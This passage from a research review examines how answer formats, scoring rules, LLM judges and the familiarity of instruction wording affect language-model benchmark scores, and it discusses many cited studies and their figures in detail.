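A more basic problem is a reply in which the scoring program finds no answer at all. In the comparison of output formats described above, Mehta also measured how often this happened. Each model answered 200 items from each benchmark five times in every format, for a total of 140,000 replies. These are the average gaps between the best and worst formats, which Mehta calls prompt wrappers, in percentage points:

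| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Mehta concludes that much of the effect of format on accuracy comes from readability. The wrapper affects whether the program can find an answer in the reply, and a reply without a readable answer scores zero. Mehta tested this with a regression that predicts accuracy from the share of readable replies, controlling for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers. A 10-point increase in readable replies went with an 8.2-point increase in accuracy.

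Part of this relationship follows from the scoring rule. Unreadable replies count as wrong, so accuracy equals the share of replies that are readable multiplied by the accuracy among them. If models were right in about 80% of their readable replies, the slope would be about 0.8 for that reason alone. The regression therefore shows where the points were lost, but not whether the unreadable replies contained correct answers. Finding that out requires scoring the same replies again with a more lenient method.

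In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) used four wordings of the same instructions to ask eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON with three fields. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies containing valid JSON fell from 98.6% under the original wording to 31.2% under another. Yet the model chose the same category under both wordings for 94% of the items, counting categories that could still be read in broken JSON. In one such reply, the category was correct but the brackets around a list were missing. Olmo-3-7B was an exception, choosing the same category in only 20% to 35% of cases. It was already unstable when the identical prompt was repeated, so the change in wording doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

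A larger comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, used 36 open models, 15 benchmarks and a prompt that asked every model to end with "Final answer: [answer]". They compared rule-based scores with the verdicts of an LLM judge, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of a sample. Then they split the difference into parsing failures, where the program found no answer, and matching errors, where it found an answer but compared it wrongly with the reference. Some of the differences, in percentage points, were:

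| Model and task | Total difference | Parsing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Gemma-3-27B followed the format almost perfectly on the passage questions but still lost 29 points under rule-based scoring, largely because its answers were longer than the reference answers. On multiple choice, rule-based scoring lowered Qwen-3-32B by about 18 places out of 36 and raised Gemma-3-4B by six. All the models were asked for the same answer format, so a scoring rule can change their ranking even when the template stays the same.

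The mathematics results seem to conflict with the close agreement that Hua and colleagues found on MATH, because both groups used software that recognises equivalent expressions. The prompts are a likely reason. Hua and colleagues included solved examples, which show the model how to mark its final answer, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not. Without those examples, the software may fail to find the answer, and then it can't check whether the answer is equivalent to the correct one.

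Scoring rules also change results on specialised benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that one model scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulation, reports that one model's failures fell from 101 to 8 and its rank reversed after an LLM judge reviewed them. The judge was a small model, so it may also have accepted some wrong answers.

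### Is an unreadable reply a wrong answer?

Whether a formatting error should count against a model depends on the purpose of the benchmark. If a company's software passes a model's JSON to a database, a reply with a missing bracket is useless even if the category is right. But in a test of scientific knowledge, a missing bracket doesn't show whether the model knows the science. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regard following a format as an important ability, but object to letting it distort scores for knowledge or reasoning. A tester can separate formatting from knowledge by reporting the share of readable replies next to the accuracy.

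Some unreadable replies contain no answer to recover. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a manual check of 500 replies found the program had failed on only 1.3%. These were mostly replies with several contradictory answers, answers lost in thousands of tokens, or endless repetition. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models* (2025), which had models extract information from clinical notes, also attributes most failed extractions to endless repetition. A more tolerant scorer should not give such replies credit. Replies that the tester cut off too early, as probably happened to some of Mehta's, are different because the model had no chance to finish.

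Testers must also decide whether to count unreadable replies as wrong or leave them out. Suppose a program can read 600 of 1,000 replies and 480 of those are correct. Accuracy is 48% if the other 400 count as wrong and 80% if they are left out. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, which makes little difference because 99.9% of its replies had a usable answer. In the cybersecurity audit, giving the worst possible mark to predictions that would otherwise be dropped lowered scores by up to 85.4 points. Leaving out unreadable replies can also make the test easier if models tend to give them on harder items.

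### The judge's own errors

An LLM judge avoids many of these problems but makes other mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judges use reference answers to mark nine models' answers to 400 quiz questions. The marking was straightforward, since human markers agreed on more than 98% of such answers, but even the best judges gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could be over 10 points off, which happens when most of the errors go in the same direction.

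A crude rule that checked whether the reply contained the reference answer ranked the nine models in almost the same order as the human markers did, with a correlation of 0.99. A scorer can be too strict and still rank models correctly if it is about equally strict with all of them. In the comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, however, the rules were much stricter with some models than with others.

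Judges are often too lenient. Thakur and colleagues report this tendency, and in *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, every judge's most common error was to accept an unfinished task as a success. But in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the judge was too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it gave the tested model a score of 62.1%, while human markers gave it 72.0%.

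A grading error that affects every template equally makes the scores wrong but not inconsistent. A judge that reacts to style is a greater danger to format comparisons, because a new template can change the style of the replies. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two judges gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing, but hardly penalised such phrasing in mathematics and programming. Judges' preference for longer answers, often reported in earlier research, has become very weak. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two replies and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Some judges still favoured a reply because of its position, though position matters less when a judge compares a single reply with a reference.

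Data from Hua and colleagues show a small sign of a judge adding variation. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when Gemini judged its own answers, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the choice of judge made almost no difference.

Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the same request, and repeated each prompt to measure how often the judges disagreed with themselves when the wording stayed the same. On average, agreement was 5.7 points lower between wordings than between repeats when judges decided whether a statement was true, and 18.1 points lower when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The second gap shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers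 reduced the five ratings to two, so much of it comes from the scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict of two small OpenAI judges in a quarter of cases, though the replies being compared were similar in quality.

Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, arguing that if a judge removes sensitivity from a benchmark, someone should measure how much the judge adds. But the judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answer to compare with, which makes the task harder. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in exam scores when judges had the official answer and a marking scheme. Without these, scores rose and judges disagreed more. The official answer also has to be complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads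 Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges that rely on references alone give low marks to correct answers that the references omit. The instability measured in *JudgeSense* is therefore probably much larger than it would be on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the reference is a single option, but it may be closer to what happens on open questions with many acceptable answers.

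## Do instruction-tuned models do worse on instructions unlike those they were trained on?

The experiments so far leave open whether unfamiliarity is one reason a model does badly with a prompt. Testing this requires models whose instruction-tuning data is public, and several existed by 2023. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested three families of them in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. Flan-T5 is Google's T5 model tuned on Flan, a large collection of tasks with instruction templates. Alpaca is a LLaMA model tuned on about 52,000 instructions that another language model wrote, and T0 is a version of T5 tuned on P3, a collection of templates.

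### Familiar and new instructions on the same questions

Sun and colleagues recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing and asked them to write the instructions they would use. Twelve students wrote one instruction for each task, which gave 319 instructions. The familiar instructions came from each model's training collection. For example, a familiar instruction includes the words "you have to pick the correct option", and a new one includes "after carefully examining each answer".

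Both kinds then introduced the same questions, from MMLU and from 14 tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a small selection from a benchmark that many research groups wrote together. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when new instructions replaced familiar ones. The three middle columns are groups of BIG-bench Lite tasks:

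| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Two-way classification | Multi-class classification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++, 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

The overall drops in the paper's table range from 2.2 to 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.8. The paper's text gives larger figures, an average of "over five points" and a drop of 6.9 for the 11B Flan-T5. Both sets of figures are unchanged in the later version that Sun and colleagues submitted to ICLR, where the paper appeared in 2024. But that version's chart of the overall drops matches the table, so the table's figures are the ones to use. The later version also adds significance tests, in which every overall drop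 except that of T0++ is significant at the 5% level.

The overall figure is a plain average of the other four columns, so a large drop in one column can dominate it. Without the multi-class tasks, the average drop for both Alpaca models is 2.3 points. The 57 subjects of MMLU make up only one column, in which the scores of four of the five models changed by less than a point. Someone who has read only the abstract might expect new instructions to lower MMLU scores more than they did.

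Scores also varied more across new instructions. The 11B Flan-T5's accuracy on the BIG-bench question-answering tasks had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across new instructions, compared with 1.8 across familiar ones. So some new instructions must have worked about as well as familiar ones, while others did much worse.

The comparison is weakened because the two sets of instructions differ in more than familiarity. The familiar ones came from published collections and were general enough to suit every task of a given type, while the students wrote most of theirs for a single task. Scores would also fall if the students wrote worse instructions. The scoring method is less likely to explain the drop, since Sun and colleagues report that matching the model's written answer gave the same accuracy as comparing probabilities in most cases.

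The performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink with model size among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. When Sun and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same tuning as Alpaca, it scored higher than the original LLaMA, but the gap narrowed in only three of six groups of tasks. Adding one solved example to the prompt narrowed Alpaca-7B's gap on MMLU from 2.2 points to 1.1, although its scores then depended more on which example the prompt contained.

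They found that scores for generated text also dropped, though these drops are harder to interpret. Flan-T5-3B had trained on summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset, so only the instruction was new to it. Its ROUGE-2 score, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with the reference, fell from 41.5 to 32.3. Its BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, stayed at 95.3. The new instructions may have changed the wording of the summaries more than their content. But BERTScore changed so little in all of these tests that it could also have missed a real loss.

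### When a wrong instruction works as well as a right one

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the 11B Flan-T5 instructions that were wrong for the task but familiar from training. One of the seven BIG-bench tasks was to identify the language of a sentence. The wrong instruction for it announced a set of four words and asked for the category they belong to. The average accuracies over the seven tasks, from the later version of the paper, were:

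| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar training task | 60.5% |
| Familiar, from a different kind of task | 57.4% |
| New and correct, from the students | 56.8% |
| New and correct, from the task's designer | 56.4% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 39.3% |
| Familiar, from the most similar task, with "not" added | 30.0% |

Wrong but familiar instructions worked about as well as correct but unfamiliar ones, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the wrong ones worked better. The wrong instructions led by 0.6 points, while accuracy varied by about 2 points from one instruction to another of the same kind. They did better on four tasks and worse on three.

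The wrong instructions came from tasks with the same kind of output, such as a choice from a list, which may explain why they matched the correct ones. The model may have worked out the task from the item itself, since a sentence followed by a list of languages leaves little doubt about what to do, and used the instruction mainly to tell what form the answer should take. It did not ignore the wording altogether. Adding "not" halved the average score, presumably because the model often obeyed it, although the word made almost no difference on two of the seven tasks.

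The gap between the first and third rows is better evidence that familiarity matters. Both kinds of instruction were correct, but scores were 3.7 points higher with the familiar ones. Scores were no higher with the designers' instructions than with the students', so careless writing by the students probably doesn't explain the difference.

If familiarity matters, an instruction that is only slightly unfamiliar should do less harm than a very unfamiliar one. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the model's internal representation at the second-to-last layer, at the point where it produces the first token of its answer. They then computed the distance between the representation under a new instruction and the one under the nearest familiar instruction. For the 11B Flan-T5, the averages were:

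| Tasks | Distance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| Two-way classification | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| Multi-class classification | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| Question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

The order is what the familiarity explanation predicts, and familiarity may also explain why performance on MMLU fell so little. The students wrote general multiple-choice instructions for it, which were probably much like those in the training data. But there are only four groups, and a finer comparison found only a weak relationship. Each extra unit of distance was associated with a further loss of about 0.2%, with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

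The direction of cause is also unclear, because a representation this close to the output probably reflects the answer the model is about to give. Any instruction that changes the answer, even just because it is confusing, would then also look distant. The distances are consistent with a penalty for unfamiliar instructions, but they would look much the same if the new instructions were just harder to follow.

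### Rewriting the test to match the training

If an unfamiliar format lowers scores, translating the test prompts into the training format should raise them. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, using a method called Unified Instruction Tuning. They trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose prompts define the task at length and can include solved examples. They tested it on four collections with other styles, some very terse. In CrossFit, for example, the whole instruction for a summary can be "Summarize:".

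GPT-3.5 rewrote the test instructions in the training style after seeing a few handmade pairs. For comparison, Liang and colleagues also used a simple rule that copied whatever fitted into the template and left the other fields blank. These are the percentages of replies that matched the reference exactly, with a training format that contained a task definition and correctly solved examples:

| Test collection | Original prompts | Template filled by rule | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
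|---|---|---|---|
| DiversePrompt | 0.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| Flan | 11.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| CrossFit | 0.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| PromptSource | 6.6 | 27.3 | 29.2 |
| Average | 4.6 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

The rise from 4.6% to 36.3% may not be due to format alone. The simple rule, which achieved nearly all of it, also added solved examples that the original prompt did not contain. For a Flan item, it left the task definition empty and filled the field for examples with randomly chosen items from Flan's training set. Such examples can raise scores even when the format is familiar, because they also show the model what the task is.

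The rewriting by GPT-3.5 added 2 points to the rule's result. With the other three versions of the training format, which include incorrect examples, explanations or both, it added between 2.4 and 3.6 points. These gains give a more cautious estimate of how much a familiar style of instruction helps once the template and examples are in place. Dividing the remaining 30 points between template and examples would require adding the same examples to the original prompts, and Liang and colleagues report no such test.

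Exact matching exaggerates the failures but doesn't fully explain them. Even on ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for shared words, the average was only 10.8 with the original prompts and 46.6 with the rewritten ones, so the model's outputs were mostly quite unlike the reference.

Liang and colleagues also left the test prompts unchanged and instead rewrote other collections in the style of Super-NaturalInstructions before adding them to the training data. This helped too, but much less.

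Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, asked models how two people or organisations in a sentence were related. They presented the same sentences both as multiple-choice questions, a familiar kind of task for these models, and as relation extraction, which they treat as unfamiliar. Models scored lower on relation extraction in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, with changes from −24.2 to +15.0 points.

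This comparison has a similar confound. The multiple-choice version gave each option as a full sentence, for example that a person was an employee of a named institute, while the other version used labels like "per:schools_attended". A sentence is easier to check against a text than a label, so the familiar multiple-choice version may also have been easier.

### Controlling what the model trains on

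A better experiment trains the same model in different ways and keeps the test the same. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model fine-tuned on prompts that always called the four moves up, down, left and right solved 98% of test puzzles when the prompt used those names. It solved none when the prompt used other names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

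Lin and colleagues then kept a renamed prompt but counted only the old names as correct, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. It had been finding the right moves but naming them with the words from its training, whatever the prompt said. Early in fine-tuning, the model's replies mostly used the new names, but it lost this ability as training continued, so the starting model was not the cause. When they trained the model on prompts that renamed the moves at random, it solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with names it had never seen. A Llama model behaved similarly.

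This is strong evidence that narrow training can make a model fail on an instruction it could otherwise follow. But it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary models, because nearly 4,000 training examples shared one set of command names, while a normal instruction collection contains many tasks and templates. Renaming the moves also changes what the model must write, which is a larger change than rewording a request.

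Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, provides a test closer to ordinary rewording. The task was to decide whether a product is relevant to a shopper's search. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with one of two instructions and tested each resulting model with ten, including both of the training instructions. The accuracies, from the model's written answers, were:

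| Test instruction | Before fine-tuning | Trained on instruction 1 | Trained on instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Instruction 10 | 66.5% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Average of the other eight | 65.6% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

Each model scored about 3 points higher on the instruction it had trained on than on the other nine. Most of that advantage did not come from familiarity, because instructions 1 and 10 also produced higher scores than the rest in the model that had not trained on them. A fairer estimate compares scores on the same instruction with and without training on it. By this measure, familiarity added 1.5 points for instruction 1 and 1.3 points for instruction 10. It added about 1 point for each when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels instead of reading the written answer.

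These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, so some of the difference may be luck. However, the comparison avoids the main weakness in Sun and colleagues' work, since a badly written instruction would lower both models' scores. The penalty is also smaller than most of the overall drops Sun and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because Choi's instructions all described one task with the same two labels.

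### Tuned models can be steadier and still prefer familiar instructions

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared the original LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction collection, and found the tuned versions more consistent on almost every measure.

On MMLU, the base model's accuracy had a spread of 1.6 points across three instructions, while the tuned models had spreads between 0.2 and 1.1. This is modest evidence, because there were only three instructions and the base model answered only 31% of the four-option questions correctly. The results on factual statements were mixed. Fierro and colleagues tested whether a model completed a statement the same way after they reworded it, for instance from "was born in" to "is originally from". The base model was consistent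 81.9% of the time, and the tuned models between 80.5% and 84.8%. Only six of the ten tuned models improved on the base model by more than 1.4 points, the threshold Fierro and colleagues set for a real difference.

The two sets of results can both be right because they answer different questions. Fierro and colleagues compared tuned models with a base model, while Sun and colleagues compared familiar with new instructions in models that were all tuned. An invented example shows how the findings fit together. Suppose the tuning data contains instructions A and B but not C and D:

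| | A | B | C | D | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 36% | 33% | 39% | 9 points |
| Tuned model | 45% | 45% | 42% | 41% | 4 points |

Tuning raised every score and more than halved the spread, but the tuned model still scored 3.5 points lower on new instructions than on familiar ones. Fierro and colleagues could not have detected such a gap because they did not separate the instructions the models had trained on from the rest. They also gave the base and tuned models different prompts, choosing what seemed natural for each, which would tend to exclude very unfamiliar prompts.

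Choi's main experiment shows some of this pattern in newer models. The models ranked web passages by how well they answer a query, and all ten test instructions were new. Fine-tuning on a single instruction reduced the variation in results across the ten by 54% to 71% in the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was already much steadier, and its variation did not reliably change. So training on one wording can make a model steadier on others, at least if it starts out unstable.

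Tuning can also make a model more fragile when the prompt restricts how it may answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compares base and tuned models from three families under constraints that ban certain tokens from the response. The tuned models' scores fell by between 17% and 48%. One base model's score rose by 7%, and the other two fell by 8% and 11%. The paper's explanation is that tuning teaches a small set of response templates, and that the model has no good alternative when a constraint blocks one. That is plausible, but a base model whose answers are mediocre to begin with also has less room to get worse. The constraints affect the response more than the wording of the request, so a model that handles paraphrased instructions consistently could still fail under them.

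### What newer tests can and cannot establish

Researchers can't repeat the comparison by Sun and colleagues on the leading models of 2026, because the developers don't publish their instruction data. Sun and colleagues left out Llama-2-Chat for the same reason. Choi and Lin and colleagues got around the problem by training models further themselves, which works only for models that outsiders can fine-tune. For other models, researchers can measure whether rewording an instruction changes the result, but they have to guess whether the wording was unfamiliar to the model.

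Dong, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models now score near the maximum on IFEval, a benchmark of following explicit instructions. They argue that this doesn't guarantee reliable service to users who phrase things differently, and test models on "cousin prompts", which express similar requests with small differences. The request can also change slightly, so a model might fail on a cousin prompt because the request is harder or because the wording is different.

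Other results fit the idea that tuned models depend on familiar prompts, without proving it. Munjal and colleagues found that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no solved examples. The largest drop was 32.67%, for Llama3-70B. The tuned models caught up only when the prompt included examples, which they interpret as reliance on particular prompting patterns. Base models also did better on a benchmark of medical calculations. But the scoring program may have missed some correct answers when the prompt had no examples, which could explain part of the gap.

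Specialised training does not necessarily help with unfamiliar wording either. Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, 2024) collected prompts from medical doctors and tried them on seven models, some general and some trained on clinical data. Accuracy varied substantially with phrasing for all seven, especially the clinical models. Their training may have covered the subject matter but included fewer ways of asking about it, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

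## Does practice with a benchmark's question format explain differences between models?

Unfamiliar wording lowered scores by a few points for the models that Sun and colleagues tested, but an unfamiliar way of answering can lower scores much more. Letter scoring requires a model to find the right answer in a list and reply with its label, which ordinary text seldom involves. A model trained on this task can outscore one that wasn't, even if both have learned the same facts.

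### One question scored in two ways

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, use an ARC question about what is most likely to give a person a fever. The correct answer is B. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the scoring method can change a model's answer:

| Option | Log-probability of the text | Characters | Log-probability per character | Probability of the letter |
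|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. a leg muscle relaxing after exercise | −22.2 | 37 | −0.60 | 0.31 |
| B. a bacterial population in the bloodstream | −18.9 | 42 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| C. several viral particles on the skin | −18.0 | 36 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| D. carbohydrates being digested in the stomach | −28.6 | 44 | −0.65 | 0.22 |

Cloze scoring without a length correction picks C, the shortest option. Dividing each option's score by its number of characters, including the space before it, gives B, the correct answer. Letter scoring gives A, because this model slightly favors the first letter. So two of the three methods mark the model wrong even though it has the relevant knowledge.

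Besides length, scores need correcting for how likely each answer's wording is whatever the question. For example, Gu and colleagues point out that "Whirlpool bath" is a less likely phrase than "Bathtub". They tried cloze scoring on 15 base models with no correction and with each of the three corrections described earlier, and chose one version for each benchmark to use with every model. On average, this lowered scores by at most 1.1 points compared with choosing the best version for each model separately.

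*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced the term "symbol binding" for the skill of linking an option to its label. It measures this skill by reordering the options and checking whether the model still picks the same one. A model that picks the same wrong option in every order scores well, so the measure separates binding from knowledge. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a wrong letter.

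The two skills also seem to be separate steps inside the model. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports evidence that models select an option before the prompt's request for a response, and link it to its letter only shortly before answering.

### How published scores for one model came to differ

Developers have used both methods under the same benchmark name. Gu and colleagues collected scores on ARC-Challenge from Hugging Face's leaderboard, Meta's Llama 2 paper and Llama 3 model card, and the paper on Mistral 7B, and added their own:

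| Where the score appeared | Solved examples | Scoring | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 25 | cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | 49.4 | |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably cloze | 48.8 | |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | letter | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | letter | 67.3 | 79.3 |

The two models have similar scores on the leaderboard but are 11 points apart on Meta's model card, even though both sources describe their test as ARC-Challenge with 25 examples.

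Cloze scoring tends to hide differences between strong models. It doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", and the model can't compare the options because the prompt doesn't include them. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letter scoring but only 69.0% with cloze scoring. Letter scoring tends to hide differences between weak models. The eight weakest of the 15 models were close to random guessing with letter scoring, although they did better than chance with cloze scoring.

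Gu and colleagues therefore run every model both ways and keep the higher score. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what each model can do, but two models in the same table may have been tested in different formats. Llama-2-7B's score of 54.2% comes from cloze scoring and Llama-2-13B's 67.3% from answer letters, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for both, and 14 on Meta's model card, which used letters for both. Much of the larger model's lead therefore appears only when the prompt lists the answer options.

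### Which tasks favour which method

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with up to 24 billion parameters. Two of their benchmarks have not come up so far. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing a practical task makes sense, and WinoGrande asks which of two words fits a blank. The average accuracies, without solved examples, were:

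| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Their explanation is that HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande ask for the continuation of a text, which models learn to produce in pretraining, while the other benchmarks require models to compare the options. Nearly all the models followed this pattern. One exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, which did better with letters on all eight benchmarks.

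The preferences are less fixed than the averages suggest, because a single solved example can reverse them. Qwen3-14B scored 26.9% on HellaSwag with letters, barely above chance, but 87.0% after one example, well above its one-example cloze score of 75.6%. The same reversal happened in all six Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 50.9% with letters. An example could also greatly raise cloze scores, as when Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 31.1% to 70.8% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the gap between the methods therefore comes from prompts that don't make clear what kind of answer the tester wants.

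Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier on each model's own successes and failures to choose a method for each item. Compared with using the better method for the whole benchmark, this added an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It added less than a point on ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. A classifier trained on human judgements of which method suited an item did worse than the better single method on nearly every benchmark, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

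The large gains are probably an artefact, because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. Take Llama-3.2-1B on PIQA, where it scored 49.1% with letters, about what a model would get by always picking the same one. The classifier could send the items where that letter is correct to letter scoring and leave the rest to cloze scoring, which gets 76.7% right. The combined accuracy would be

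0.491 + 0.509 × 0.767 = 0.881,

and the reported figure is 88.4%. The same calculation gives 72.1% on HellaSwag, where the reported figure is 71.8%. A test-taker who knew where the right answer was could do this without any insight into formats. The safer estimate of what a suitable format gains is the difference between the two columns of the table, which ranges from 7.5 points on WinoGrande to about 36 on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge.

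### When a model learns each way of answering

Following one model through training can show when it learns to answer in a format, which comparisons of finished models can't. Gu and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-0424. When the model had to answer with a letter, its MMLU score stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Later the letter score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

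Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, did this for individual facts. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, and asked for each fact in six ways. A fact counted as retrievable when the average probability of the correct answer over ten wordings, corrected for guessing, exceeded 0.6. A way of asking counted as learned once a quarter of the facts were retrievable through it:

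| Way of asking | When the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 training steps |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice with four options | 99,000 |
| Picking the option that is not correct | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | the long-context stage, after the main pretraining |

The model began to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly 29,000 steps after it could answer in completion format, a short delay in a pretraining run of roughly 1.4 million steps. Negated questions and true-or-false statements took much longer. A tester who used only those two formats would have concluded for most of the run that the model knew almost nothing.

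Elhelo and colleagues also asked whether a fact becomes available everywhere at once. If a model kept its facts in a single store, a fact *f* should be retrievable through task *t* as soon as the model can retrieve it in some other way and has learned the task. Writing E for the step at which each of these happens, the prediction is

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other task), E(t)).

It failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task that could test it, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters. These percentages depend on the cut-off for "retrievable", and a stricter cut-off lowered the larger model's failure rate to 33.5%.

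Multiple choice had the lowest failure rate, 28%, and completion the highest, 68%. Once the model could do multiple choice, it could pick out most of the facts it could produce in other formats, but it could not yet produce many of the facts it could pick out of a list. So letter scoring can underestimate the knowledge of a model that hasn't learned the format, and give a model that has learned it credit for rather shallow knowledge.

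Wording the output correctly doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Elhelo and colleagues searched fully trained models for small groups of components that matter for one fact in one task. Removing such a group from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on that fact in that task by an average of 29% to 89%, depending on the task, but changed accuracy on other facts and tasks by no more than 8%.

### Training on the test task

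Models also differ in how much practice their developers have given them with benchmark tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks when training a model. This can happen without leakage, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. For example, the developers of Qwen put instruction data into pretraining, those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and those of Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

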